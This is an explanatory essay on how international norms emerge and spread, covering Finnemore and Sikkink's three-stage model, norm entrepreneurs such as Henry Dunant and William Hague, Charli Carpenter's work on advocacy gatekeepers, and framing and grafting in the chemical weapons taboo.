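# How international norms emerge, spread and take hold: norm life-cycle theory, norm entrepreneurs, and the case of frontier AI

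## What an international norm is, and the three-stage model

International norms are standards of behaviour that states expect of one another. Few people now dispute that armies should spare medical staff, that governments should let women vote, or that no country should permit slavery, but each idea began with a minority. Norm life-cycle theory tries to explain how such ideas become standards for most of the world. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) divided the process into three stages in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. In the first stage, emergence, campaigners try to win over some governments. In the second, the cascade, many more states quickly adopt the norm, largely because others have. In the third, internalization, people take the norm for granted and conform almost without thinking.

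### Norms, laws, habits and interests

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". An identity here is a social role, such as "state" or "doctor". Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, breaks the definition into an actor, an action, and a sense that the actor ought to perform or avoid the action. Members of some community must agree on all three precisely enough to recognize a violator.

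A belief that does not specify who must act is only a moral principle. Most people may agree that nobody should have to live on the streets, but unless they also agree on who must provide housing, they have nobody to blame when it is missing. Jurkovich applies this point to sustainable development. Other scholars had wondered why this supposed norm had not changed what states do, since the life-cycle theory suggests it should have. She argues that it was never a norm, because it does not require any particular government to do any particular thing. Reclassifying failures this way risks making the theory look better than it is. Still, a researcher can check whether a supposed norm specifies an actor and an action before knowing how a campaign turns out.

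A norm also differs from a law. For Jurkovich, a key difference is that a norm exists only where people share it, whereas officials can pass a law that hardly anyone knows about. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished the two by enforcement. A law has a staff whose job is to secure obedience, while ordinary disapproval backs a "convention", his word for roughly what scholars now call a norm. Jurkovich finds that distinction rather technical. A law can exist without a matching norm. In Jurkovich's college dormitory, students streamed films illegally and nobody thought the worse of them. The United States has ratified the United Nations convention against torture, yet in a 2016 Reuters poll 63% of Americans said that torture was "often" or "sometimes" justified, and only 15% said never. Conversely, Finnemore (2017) observes in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* that many powerful norms,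 such as programmers' ideas of what makes good software, have little or no legal standing. Campaigners still like to tie norms to law, because a law can spell out who must do what and, in some countries, courts will enforce it.

Habits lack the moral element of norms. Many American adults drink coffee in the morning, but no one shames those who don't. But habits can become norms when people who deal with each other regularly come to expect the usual conduct. Finnemore gives the example of engineers who came to prefer one protocol for managing devices on a network simply through repeated use.

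A norm has to be shared, so a private attitude is not a norm, however strongly held. American officials urged governments for some time not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, but in Finnemore's judgement a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 group of large economies agreed. People can also recognize and follow a norm they privately dislike, as most people who wear neckties do.

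The line between norms and interests is harder to draw. A government may follow a norm to keep its standing among other governments, which is itself a kind of interest. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore think asking whether conduct is "norm-based" or "interest-based" often misses the point. The two ideas still differ, because a norm is a shared judgement about right conduct that may or may not suit the actor who follows it. An interest carries no such judgement and can belong to one actor alone.

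Scholars usually distinguish regulative norms, which order and constrain behaviour, from constitutive norms, which create new actors, interests or categories of action. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare classes the nuclear taboo, the shared aversion to using nuclear weapons, as regulative and the understanding of what it means to be a state as constitutive. Some writers add evaluative (or prescriptive) norms, which express what good actors do, for example that good states do not plunder other countries. Finnemore and Sikkink find it puzzling that researchers so often leave this category out, since "oughtness" is what sets norms apart from other rules. Evaluation therefore seems better treated as an aspect of every norm than as a separate kind.

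"Good" here means good in the eyes of those who hold the norm. Slaveholders, and many people who owned no slaves, believed that slavery was appropriate, and the institution could not have lasted without that belief. Finnemore and Sikkink use "norm" to mean a single standard of behaviour, and they regard slavery and sovereignty as collections of norms whose mix has varied over time.

### Two logics of action, and the quarrel over whether norms matter

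In *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, March and Olsen (1998) give two explanations for why a government might obey a standard that no world police force upholds. Under the logic of consequences, an actor compares the likely results of its options, knowing that others are doing the same, and picks the one that best serves its aims. Under the logic of appropriateness, an actor works out what kind of situation it is in and which of its roles applies, then does what the rules of that role require.

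The distinction matters to anyone who wants to change a government's conduct. If the government is acting on calculation, they need to change the rewards and penalties it faces. If it is following a role, it may be enough to persuade its leaders that a responsible state, or a democracy, behaves differently in such a case.

March and Olsen do not think any action belongs wholly to one logic, and they review several ways scholars have combined the two. An actor may follow whichever logic is clearer, calculating when it knows its interests but is unsure what its role demands, and following the rule when its role is clear but the consequences are not. Or it may use one logic for the large decision and the other for the details. The balance may also shift with experience, as actors enter a relationship for what they can get out of it and then develop identities and rules that they pass on to their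 successors. Committed partisans of either logic treat the other as a special case of their own. The idea of a shift with experience is closest to the life-cycle theory, which also ends in habit.

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by states' competition for power, rely on the logic of consequences. As March and Olsen describe their view, international institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and are most likely to arise when one dominant state or a stable coalition expects to gain from them. If so, norms have little effect of their own, and the rules will change when the interests of powerful states change. Neoliberal institutionalists are more hopeful about cooperation, but they also see states as self-interested and calculating, making rules for mutual benefit.

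Constructivists reply that this takes too much as given. A state's interests depend partly on its leaders' ideas about what a state is and how a respectable one behaves, and those ideas come from the society of states around it. Women's suffrage supports the constructivist view. Governments had no obvious interest in granting it, and no great power imposed it. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that New Zealand, Australia and Finland came first, with the United States and Britain ten to twenty years behind. A realist might answer that votes for women did not weaken a state's military security. Partly for that reason, Finnemore and Sikkink drew their other main set of examples from the laws of war, where norms limit governments in a field that governments consider essential to their sovereignty.

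The quarrel is fairly recent, since earlier realists such as E. H. Carr and Hans Morgenthau wrote at length about morality and legitimacy. Finnemore and Sikkink blame the later neglect of norms on political scientists' enthusiasm for measurement and their borrowing from economics in the 1970s and 1980s, when they tended to describe states' goals only in material terms. Constructivists brought norms back in the late 1980s, but they struggled to explain how norms could change if actors do what existing norms require. The life-cycle model was an attempt to explain such change.

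### Detecting a norm

Norms, like interests and threats, can't be observed directly, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink look for justifications. Because a norm involves a shared moral judgement, actors who break it tend to explain themselves, and researchers can find those explanations in speeches and documents. In their example, from the 1990s, a campaign to ban anti-personnel land mines was gathering support, and the United States explained why it felt compelled to go on using mines in South Korea. It would have had no need to do so without an emerging norm against mines.

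The example shows why scholars judge a norm's strength separately from compliance. American practice in Korea had not changed, yet the norm was already affecting what the government felt it had to say. Judging the two separately also avoids circular argument, because a researcher who infers a norm from behaviour cannot then use the norm to explain that behaviour.

Jurkovich objects that justification is poor evidence of a norm, because people also give moral reasons for acts that are admirable but optional. In April 2017, 41 donors, mostly states, pledged six billion dollars in humanitarian aid for Syria, and governments described their gifts as the right thing to do. She doubts that a state that broke its pledge would have suffered for it. In her view, the proof of a norm is that others respond to violations by shaming the violator or imposing some other social penalty.

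This is a strong objection to treating praise and fine words as signs of a norm. It is weaker against the Korean example, where the United States was excusing a breach rather than taking credit for a good deed. Governments seldom make excuses unless they expect criticism. But an excuse shows only that the speaker expects disapproval, so evidence that other states did disapprove would strengthen the case.

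Both methods work poorly for the most deeply rooted norms, because people rarely break or discuss them. Finnemore and Sikkink gave the example of *International Organization*, the journal that published their article, which had carried only one piece on gender or women in its first fifty years. They thought this was probably because it had not occurred to authors that the subject belonged in the field, rather than because editors had been rejecting such work.

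### Where the vocabulary came from

Research on norms borrowed the word "entrepreneur" from sociology. Howard Becker coined "moral entrepreneur" in *Outsiders* (1963), a study of how societies come to label some people as deviant. The term covered both people who create rules, typically crusading reformers convinced that they must act against some evil, and people who enforce them. Becker's portrait of the crusader was unflattering and showed considerable self-righteousness.

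In 1990 the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann wrote about "transnational moral entrepreneurs", people who campaign across borders on moral issues. He was studying prohibition regimes, the rules by which states jointly outlaw an activity such as the slave trade. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later introduced the term "norm entrepreneurs", which *Social Norms and Social Roles* (Sunstein 1996) described as "people interested in changing social norms". In *We Are All Entrepreneurs Now*, Pozen (2008) found that scholars had developed the two concepts with hardly any reference to each other. Finnemore and Sikkink were a partial exception, since they drew on both Nadelmann and Sunstein.

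They also took the term "norm cascade" from Sunstein, but changed what it described. Sunstein was writing about individuals within a society. He argued that many people publicly conform to norms they do not privately support, so the existing order is more fragile than it looks. A small shock may make it easier to speak out. Each person who does so makes it easier for the next, and this "norm bandwagon" can continue until the defenders of the old norm face disapproval instead. He used "cascade" to mean a rapid shift of this sort towards new norms, and thought something like it had happened in the attack on apartheid and the fall of Communism.

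In Sunstein's account, much of the support for the new norm already existed but was hidden. Finnemore and Sikkink apply the term to states, and have in mind governments that really opposed the norm and gave in under pressure from others. The two processes can look alike from outside because both start slowly and then speed up suddenly.

### The three stages

Finnemore and Sikkink generalized their model from research in political science, law, economics, sociology and psychology. They noticed that legal theorists, sociologists and international relations scholars had independently found a similar pattern. Their main claim is that different people, with different motives and methods, drive change at each stage.

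| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Dominant mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through organizational platforms | Empathy, altruism, commitment to an idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States, international organizations, networks of norm entrepreneurs | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Socialization, through praise, censure, sanctions and incentives |
| Internalization | Professions and bureaucracies | Little conscious motive, since actors no longer weigh whether to conform | Professional training, repetition and habit |

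An organizational platform is the body or network from which an entrepreneur promotes the norm, such as a charity or a United Nations agency. The motives in the cascade row are those of the states that adopt the norm; the governments and campaigners pressing them may have different motives. The tipping point between emergence and the cascade comes when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put this critical mass at no less than about a third of all states.

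Later critics have questioned whether norms pass through distinct stages. If norms do, the model would resolve some old disputes. For example, scholars who disagree about whether states follow norms by choice or out of habit may be studying norms of different ages. In the 1860s the founders of the Red Cross had to persuade commanders that armies could protect the wounded and those who cared for them and still win, while later soldiers learned the rule in training.

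Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that completing the life cycle is "not an inevitable process" and that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement against alcohol, for example, fell short despite a powerful international campaign that shared many organizers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Nearly two decades later, Finnemore suggested that failure may be the most common outcome. She added that even old norms can weaken, and cited Russia's actions in Crimea as a sign that the norm against taking territory by force might be in flux.

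The model also departs from the usual contrast between the two logics, acting from a sense of what is appropriate and acting from calculation. Finnemore and Sikkink found in the case studies that successful norm entrepreneurs are principled but also calculate with great care. They choose their means to fit their ends, as any rational actor would, but their goal is to change what other people want and consider proper. Finnemore and Sikkink call this "strategic social construction".

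Suffragettes, for example, broke windows and went on hunger strike. They violated the standards of the day and accepted punishment for it to draw attention to their exclusion from politics. Governments can act with similar aims. The United States indicted five Chinese hackers in May 2014 partly, according to Finnemore, to dispel any expectation that state-sponsored spying for commercial advantage was acceptable.

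In making this claim, Finnemore and Sikkink disagreed with a compromise that the editors of the same journal issue had proposed. Constructivists would explain where actors' preferences come from, and rational choice theorists would explain the bargaining that began once those preferences were settled. But in the campaigns over slavery and suffrage, the bargaining was about the preferences themselves, and about who counted as a person or a citizen. Game theory can explain the campaigner's choice of tactics and how new information alters an opponent's strategy, but it has more trouble explaining a change in what the opponent wants. Sociologists had not explained well why some ideas persuade people and others don't. Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that the field had no good theory of persuasion, although the first stage of their model depends on persuasion.

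## Norm entrepreneurs and the organizations they work through

Finnemore and Sikkink had no general theory of persuasion, so they turned to accounts of how particular norms began. These accounts allow luck a large role, but most successful norms had entrepreneurs with strong views about proper conduct and an organizational platform from which to promote those views. The entrepreneur's work can be divided into four tasks: naming a problem, supplying information about it, winning over an organization, and persuading the first states.

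### Henry Dunant and the first Geneva Convention

Finnemore and Sikkink trace the rule that armies must spare the wounded and their doctors to the efforts of one man, Henry Dunant of Geneva. In *Birth of an idea*, François Bugnion (2012) gives more people a part in it. He is a former director of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which grew out of Dunant's campaign, but he is frank about its founders' quarrels.

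On 24 June 1859 the French and their Piedmontese allies fought the Austrians at Solferino in northern Italy. Fifteen hours of fighting left 6,000 dead and nearly 40,000 wounded. The French army had four veterinary surgeons for every thousand horses but only one doctor for every thousand men, and it had left most of its doctors behind for lack of transport. Dunant reached a nearby town that day, hoping to see the French emperor, Napoleon III, about his indebted company in Algeria. Instead he spent three days nursing soldiers from both sides and organizing local volunteers.

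Other people also helped the wounded, but in Bugnion's view the world remembers Dunant because he wrote about it. *A Memory of Solferino* (1862) begins as a conventional war story, with flags and bugles, and then describes the wounded dying of thirst and infection. Dunant presented this as an injustice, because the soldiers' countries had demanded every sacrifice of them and then deserted them. He ended by proposing that each country set up a volunteer relief society in peacetime and that governments sign a convention to protect the work.

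Dunant had 1,600 copies printed and set aside 400 to give away, sending the book to sovereigns, ministers, generals and writers. Translations into Dutch, Italian and German soon followed, and Charles Dickens published long extracts in his magazine. The book aroused sympathy, and the campaigners later gathered evidence to show governments that their proposals were practical. When Prussia and Austria invaded Denmark in 1864, the campaigners sent an observer to each side. They published the observers' reports in a volume with a study of volunteer relief in the American Civil War and four old treaties protecting military hospitals.

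After reading the book, Gustave Moynier contacted Dunant and found that he had given no thought to how to carry out his ideas. Moynier was a lawyer who chaired a local charity, the Geneva Public Welfare Society. He put the proposals to the Society in December 1862, but its commission decided they were too much for a local charity. Six weeks later he asked only that a few members draft a paper for a welfare congress in Berlin, and the Society agreed. The drafting committee consisted of Dunant, Moynier, two doctors and General Dufour, a prestigious Swiss commander who had once trained the young Napoleon III. At their first meeting, in February 1863, the five went well beyond their instructions and declared themselves a permanent international committee, which became the ICRC.

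The Berlin congress fell through, so the committee called its own conference in Geneva for October 1863. Dunant wanted governments to grant medical staff neutral status, so armies would not attack or capture them, but the invitation did not mention this. He then had a second circular printed in Berlin that added the proposal in the committee's name, without consulting the others. When he came home, Moynier told him drily that they had thought he was asking the impossible.

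Fourteen governments sent delegates. The British delegate argued that states should improve their own medical services. The French wanted no civilians on the battlefield and said mules would be more use than volunteer nurses. Two doctors rescued the plan by reminding the meeting of Solferino. One of them, Johan-Christian Basting of the Dutch army, then asked when the conference would discuss neutrality. This proposal interested the government delegates most, especially the military doctors, who knew how many of their colleagues died in battle. The conference recommended it to governments. With French support, Switzerland invited states to a diplomatic conference in August 1864, and sixteen attended. According to Infoplease's *Red Cross*, twelve signed the resulting Geneva Convention.

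Dunant and his colleagues carried out all four tasks, but their case does not entirely fit a model in which entrepreneurs change governments' minds. The military doctors seem to have wanted neutrality already, and the conference was more of a chance for them to say so, which is closer to Sunstein's idea of hidden support. The idea was not wholly new either. A Neapolitan doctor, Ferdinando Palasciano, had called for the neutrality of the wounded in 1861, and a later researcher found 291 earlier treaties protecting field hospitals and medical posts, the most recent from 1800. Dunant contributed by publicizing the problem and demanding a permanent rule, agreed in peacetime. He would probably have failed without Moynier, who knew how to get a proposal through a committee.

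### Breaking the rules on purpose

Dunant exceeded his authority in Berlin, but German royal courts welcomed him warmly. The suffragettes had no such access to power, and they broke rules in public. They smashed windows, chained themselves to fences, refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike.

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that people who challenge a norm use such tactics because the old norm still determines what counts as proper behaviour, including acceptable ways to object. Women who limited themselves to conduct considered ladylike would have been respecting some of the ideas about women that kept them from voting. Refusing to pay taxes was also an argument in itself, since the state took women's money while denying them a say in how to spend it.

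Punishment could help the campaign because it forced the authorities to defend the rule openly and showed that the protesters cared enough to suffer for their cause. Finnemore and Sikkink use the suffragettes to show why campaigners may behave this way, but do not try to establish whether militancy won women the vote any sooner.

### Why entrepreneurs do it

Finnemore and Sikkink propose three motives for campaigning despite the sacrifices it can require. Empathy is the capacity to share other people's feelings, which can lead someone to care about their welfare for its own sake. Altruism is acting for another's benefit even at the risk of serious harm to oneself. Ideational commitment is belief in the ideals behind a norm, whether or not promoting it benefits the believer. At Castiglione, where Dunant nursed the wounded, the volunteers repeated *tutti fratelli*, "all brothers", as they cared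 for men who had been shooting at each other the day before. The political scientist Kristen Monroe, whom Finnemore and Sikkink cite, puts this sense of a common humanity at the centre of altruism.

Norm entrepreneurs need not act against their own interests. Suffragists worked for what they saw as women's political interests, but they had to persuade most women, who did not yet see their interests that way.

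A sceptic can reply that campaigners also want careers, money and prestige, and that their own accounts flatter them. Dunant, for example, later told a British audience that he had gone to Italy out of concern for the wounded, inspired by Florence Nightingale. Bugnion notes that he had actually gone to rescue his company. But the business trip does not explain the years of campaigning that followed, which did not make him rich. The collapse of a Geneva bank in 1867 ended his leading role in the committee. An ICRC account contrasts the "poverty-stricken old man" of later years with the movement he had started, which by then had national societies in 37 countries.

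The objection is stronger for organizations, which need money to survive. In *The NGO Scramble* (2002), Alexander Cooley and James Ron argued that aid groups competing for short-term contracts have reason to put their funding ahead of their principles, even when their staff are sincere. An organization with such motives can still promote norms, but the motives affect which norms it picks and how long it sticks with them.

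### Governments and officials as entrepreneurs

Early research mostly described norm entrepreneurs as private campaigners trying to persuade powerful states. In *Norm entrepreneurship in foreign policy*, Davies and True (2017) argue that senior officials can be norm entrepreneurs too. Their case is William Hague, British foreign secretary from 2010 to 2014, who launched the Preventing Sexual Violence in Conflict Initiative in 2012 with the actress Angelina Jolie, then a special envoy for the UN refugee agency.

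The 1998 Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, had already made sexual violence in war an international crime. Davies and True therefore distinguish officials from outside campaigners, who put new norms on the agenda. A foreign minister can spread an established norm by changing what the government regards as its national interest. This stretches the term "norm entrepreneur", which usually means someone who promotes a new norm. The term fits Hague better if a duty to prevent such violence counts as a further norm, beyond the ban on committing it.

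Hague presented wartime rape as a threat to international peace and security, which made it a matter for foreign ministries and the UN Security Council. In The Global Observatory's *Ending Sexual Violence in Conflict* (2017), Davies and True describe how he also made deliberate use of his identity as a white, male Conservative when speaking about a crime rooted in inequality between the sexes.

Hague's office gave him resources that few private campaigners have. Lawrinson (2022), in *The limits of state-led norm entrepreneurship*, puts the initiative's budget at £15 million in 2014–15. The Foreign Office also assembled a team of doctors, lawyers, police officers and other experts and sent them to countries such as Mali and Kosovo. The team had 73 members by 2013. Hague used Britain's 2013 presidency of the G8, a group of large economies, to secure a joint declaration. In June of that year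 he chaired a Security Council debate on the subject, and the Council unanimously adopted a resolution co-sponsored by 46 states. Representatives of 125 countries attended a summit in London the following year.

Hague (2015) said that his commitment to tackling sexual violence in conflict grew out of visits to countries such as Sudan and Bosnia, where the issue came up repeatedly. While in office he had called it a moral cause, but he had also argued that sexual violence prolongs conflicts and so belongs at the centre of foreign policy. The campaign also brought Britain some prestige, though this doesn't show what motivated Hague. A government aid watchdog later credited the campaign with helping to make the country a leading voice on the issue.

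Later events suggest that Hague was more committed to the initiative than his ministry was. Lawrinson recounts that responsibility passed to a junior minister after Hague left. The budget fell below £2 million by 2018–19, and the team running the initiative shrank from 34 people before the summit to three by 2020. Hague was still pressing for more in 2021, long after he had left politics. Similarly, Brazil's government proposed principles called "Responsibility while Protecting" to govern the use of force to protect civilians, but lost interest once its foreign minister left.

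Lawrinson believes the British-led norm had reached its tipping point and begun to cascade by 2014, but also says it still depended on Britain, with no other state willing to take over. These judgements are hard to reconcile, since states in a cascade are supposed to adopt a norm largely because other states have. Signing a declaration also demands little of a government. Davies and True think the initiative has done a great deal for survivors, but they point mainly to greater public attention, workshops and support for local advocates. When they did fieldwork in 2016 in Sri Lanka, one of the initiative's focus countries, the government had still not appointed an independent inquiry into sexual violence during the country's civil war. Other critics complained that the campaign had narrowed the UN agenda on women, peace and security, and had left women little part in addressing the crimes.

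### Platforms and what they filter out

Campaigners who set up their own organization can devote it entirely to promoting their norm. Women's suffrage groups were active in many countries in the nineteenth century, but they had no international campaign until activists founded the International Women's Suffrage Association in 1904. Such organizations usually have little money and no power over governments, so they rely on persuasion, which can make them cautious about what they ask for. Moynier and his colleagues left neutrality off the agenda in 1863 because they mistakenly expected governments to refuse it.

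Several organizations can also work together as a transnational advocacy network, a loose cross-border alliance that shares information and a cause. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described what they called the boomerang pattern. Activists whose own government will not listen take their evidence to allies abroad, who lobby their own governments or an international organization to put pressure on the first government. In the late 1970s, for example, Argentine human rights groups could get little from the military junta, so they gave organizations such as Amnesty International testimony about people who had disappeared. The United States later cut military aid to Argentina.

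Sri Lankan activists have tried a similar route. According to The Global Observatory, civil society groups submitted their own reports on women's rights to a UN review in Geneva in 2017, alongside the government's response. They also sought support from foreign donors. Davies and True believe that the British initiative gave their claims more legitimacy.

The boomerang pattern works only if someone abroad takes up the cause. In *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), Clifford Bob argued that local movements compete for foreign support and adapt their demands to suit potential supporters. A group with good English and contacts in the right foreign capital may do better than one with a more serious grievance. Early research on these networks also focused mostly on large organizations in rich countries, which can make local activists seem to be passively waiting for help.

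In a book published by the Colombian research organization Dejusticia (2018), Sikkink describes an "information paradox" in which activists who expose abuses effectively can leave the public with the impression that their work is failing.

Standing international organizations have staff, money and regular access to governments, but their other work affects which norms they promote. The World Bank has leverage over the poor countries that borrow from it. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research showing that the Bank's many economists resisted norms about meeting basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. The Bank's dealings with member states and private finance have also influenced which norms it promotes. The United Nations is made up of governments, and its structure has shaped the norms it promotes on matters such as sovereignty and humanitarian relief.

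At the International Labour Organization, by contrast, each country sends four delegates who vote separately: two from the government, one representing employers and one representing workers. Adopting a convention takes a two-thirds majority, so a proposed labour standard needs support from more than governments, but no single delegation can block it.

In a forum that works by consensus, any participant can block a proposal, or agree to it only in a weaker form, however many others support the original. The Security Council gives a formal veto only to its five permanent members, who can use the threat of it in the same way. Even Hague's resolution went through several rounds of exhaustive negotiation before the unanimous vote.

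A powerful state can have much the same effect at an ordinary treaty conference. In 1864 the French delegates said that they had no authority to sign a convention that mentioned volunteer nurses. Others wanted the nurses protected, but France was the leading military power on the continent, and a treaty without it would have been worth much less. The delegates compromised by leaving volunteers out of the text but counting those with an army as part of its medical service, since they would be under military discipline. A determined opponent could have insisted on much more, but Bugnion says this compromise was enough to secure the volunteers' neutrality.

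Campaigners blocked by a veto can pursue the norm in another setting. Lawrinson draws on a distinction between a platform and a venue, the setting where actors meet to negotiate. An entrepreneur may keep the same platform and change venues. Supporters of a ban on land mines did so when they left UN talks that worked by consensus and negotiated a separate treaty. The drawback is that the states that objected may never join.

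### Gatekeepers and the causes they turn down

A campaigner who wants to use an existing organization needs somebody inside it to agree. The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied how the leading organizations in advocacy networks choose which causes to adopt, and why they pass over many that seem equally deserving.

In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) asked why campaigners had won bans on several weapons since the early 1990s while at least as many comparable weapons had attracted no campaign. She compared land mines and blinding lasers, which states had agreed to ban, with depleted uranium ammunition and autonomous weapons, which they had not. She concluded that much depended on the most connected organizations in the network, such as Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Other groups and governments pay attention to the causes these organizations adopt, and a campaigner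 whose cause they decline may never get a hearing from states. In a short summary of the argument, *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*, Carpenter urges scholars to look more closely at how these organizations choose their causes.

Carpenter and her colleagues then put the question to the people who do the choosing. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), they held focus groups with practitioners in human security, a field that covers threats to people's safety, from war to human rights abuses. The participants mentioned five kinds of influence:

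- the qualities of the entrepreneur
- the qualities of the organization considering the cause
- the wider political context
- the nature of the issue itself
- relations among organizations in the network

When they discussed particular causes, they mentioned the last two much more consistently than the others. The researchers concluded that relations within the network also affect how its members see everything else. A problem may look more serious, or easier to campaign on, once a respected organization has endorsed it, and it may look like somebody else's responsibility if it falls between two organizations' fields.

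People in focus groups may not know, or may not admit, why their organization turned an issue down, so Carpenter also followed individual campaigns for her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014). Her interest in neglected issues had started with children born of wartime rape. The book covers campaigns to win amends for civilians harmed in lawful military operations, to ban the circumcision of infant boys, and to ban autonomous weapons. The circumcision campaign never won over the major human rights organizations, although its supporters used those organizations' own language of bodily rights. A review of the book in E-International Relations notes that Carpenter sees entrepreneurs as dependent on elite gatekeepers, while some other scholars treat the two as equally powerful.

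Autonomous weapons are the most telling case because they went from a neglected cause to the subject of a campaign. Carpenter's 2011 study listed them among the neglected causes. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in late 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, began work the following spring. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why humanitarian groups chose a weapon that did not yet exist and that the public had barely heard of. They could have chosen depleted uranium, which critics say has harmed the health of thousands of people, or drones, which already caused wide public concern.

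The decision of a well-connected organization fits the timing much better than the number of victims or public alarm, neither of which can explain the choice. Military robotics was also advancing in those years, which may have helped persuade Human Rights Watch to act when it did.

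## Framing a new norm and tying it to an old prohibition

An organization such as Human Rights Watch can draw attention to a cause, but governments may still see nothing wrong with the practice it wants to stop. Campaigners try to change that by framing, which means naming and presenting an issue so that an audience sees it as a particular kind of wrong. They also use grafting, or tying the new norm to an established one so that it gains some of the older norm's authority.

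### Diagnosis, remedy and call to act

In 1988 the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford divided framing into three tasks. Campaigners have to diagnose the problem (including who is to blame), propose a remedy, and give people a reason to act rather than just agree. Dunant attempted all three in *A Memory of Solferino*. As already described, he assigned blame and proposed remedies. He also gave readers a reason to act quickly by warning that new weapons would make future battles bloodier.

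A campaign can go wrong at any of these steps. The British delegate at Geneva in 1863, for example, disputed Dunant's remedy but not his diagnosis. The call to act also has to reach the campaigners, who may lose heart. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning in difficult times from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quotes Hine-Wai Loose of the group Control Arms. She calls it a moral obligation to let people in the worst situations know that somebody is trying to stop what is happening to them.

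Keck and Sikkink borrowed two further ideas from Snow, and E-International Relations' *A Bloodless War* applies both to the campaign against land mines. Frame alignment means presenting events so that they make sense to a wider public and fit values that institutions already hold. A frame has resonance if the audience responds to it. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the audience always has views of its own. Commanders in Dunant's day regarded captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war, so he and his colleagues had to displace that idea of proper conduct to establish their own.

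### How grafting differs

The E-International Relations essay treats grafting as another name for frame alignment, but the political scientist Richard Price distinguishes the two. In *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, Price (2003) objects that "framing" makes it sound as if campaigners could present an issue however they liked. He finds "fit" and "resonance" too static, since they suggest that a new norm either matches an old one or doesn't. Grafting requires an older norm and somebody to connect the new one to it. The Red Cross founders were grafting when they reprinted four old treaties on military hospitals, which made neutrality seem less novel.

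Price takes two examples from Ann Marie Clark's history of Amnesty International. "Disappearances" had no name until Amnesty began to treat them as a category of abuse, so the main task was framing. Norms against extrajudicial killings, in which governments kill people without trial, emerged quickly once the issue reached the international agenda, because states had already accepted the human rights standards that such killings violate. Price concedes that critics have some reason to fault scholars in this field for neglecting failures, so we cannot tell from successes like this one how often grafting fails.

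Campaigners often frame and graft at the same time. Opponents of cutting girls' genitals won little support while they called the practice "female circumcision", because many societies value the circumcision of boys. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, the campaign gained many more supporters once activists called the practice "mutilation" and included it in a wider campaign on "violence against women". The new name removed the favourable comparison with male circumcision, and the wider campaign connected the practice to human rights norms that governments found harder to dismiss.

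### Gas and the old rule against poison

Price's main case is chemical weapons. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) asked why, out of countless innovations in weaponry, these weapons carry a moral stigma.

The rule against poison is much older than modern gas weapons. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* traces the first written version to a Franco-German treaty of 1675. When governments met at The Hague in 1899 to write down the laws of war, they adopted an article against poison with no controversy and hardly any discussion. Price takes this as a sign that nobody thought the rule needed a reason.

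The same conference adopted a separate declaration against projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gases. No army yet had such shells as a standard weapon, and Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates agreed largely because they did not expect the ban to matter much. In 1915 Germany got round the wording by releasing chlorine from cylinders instead of shells, as the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* explains. The Allies soon used gas as well.

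The declaration had failed to prevent gas warfare, but it remained useful as a precedent. The Treaty of Versailles cited the earlier prohibition when it denied gas to Germany. A treaty drafted in Washington in 1922 repeated the ban. It never came into force, but diplomats based the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on its clause, and the Protocol became the centre of the norm. Each time, delegates could believe they were only reaffirming an existing rule. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to the later bans without the one from 1899. The ICRC's *Asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases* traces the prohibition up to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

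Price argues that the association with poison helped to sustain this prohibition. One likely reason is that the poison rule was broader than the gas declaration. It did not distinguish between shells and cylinders, and it bound the United States, which had rejected the ban on gas shells at both Hague conferences. If gas was a kind of poison, campaigners also did not need to show that it was worse than high explosive. Price noticed that people who condemned gas as cruel during the First World War seldom compared it with other weapons, while its defenders often did.

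The defenders of gas had a case. Germany argued that it was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. In the US Senate debate on the Geneva Protocol, David Reed complained that the ban would force troops to stab or shoot enemies they could have blinded for an hour and disarmed. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) adds that the American Legion, a veterans' organization, declared gas one of the most humane weapons of war in 1926. The strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who had been gassed himself, agreed. For the soldiers in Erich Maria Remarque's novel *All Quiet on the Western Front*, tanks embodied the horror of war more than anything else. Price therefore denies that cruelty can explain why governments outlawed gas but kept high explosive.

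He finds the other usual explanations incomplete too. An American general called gas the most promising weapon against Japanese troops in caves, so its disuse cannot be explained simply by a lack of military value. Fear of retaliation did much to restrain Hitler, but it cannot explain why countries with gas also held back against enemies that could not reply in kind. Price and Tannenwald cite France in Algeria and the United States in Korea. They also ask why governments feared retaliation with gas more than with incendiary bombs.

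A more troublesome rival explanation for Price is that people are born with an aversion to toxic substances. If so, linking gas to poison worked because it drew attention to an aversion people already felt. *Poison Weapons Taboo* contrasts this theory, which Michael Mandelbaum proposed, with Price's view that the taboo began with rulers who wanted to exclude from the struggle for power a weapon they could not defend themselves against. An inborn aversion would explain some of the dread of gas, but not why many soldiers grudgingly came to accept it as they grew used to it.

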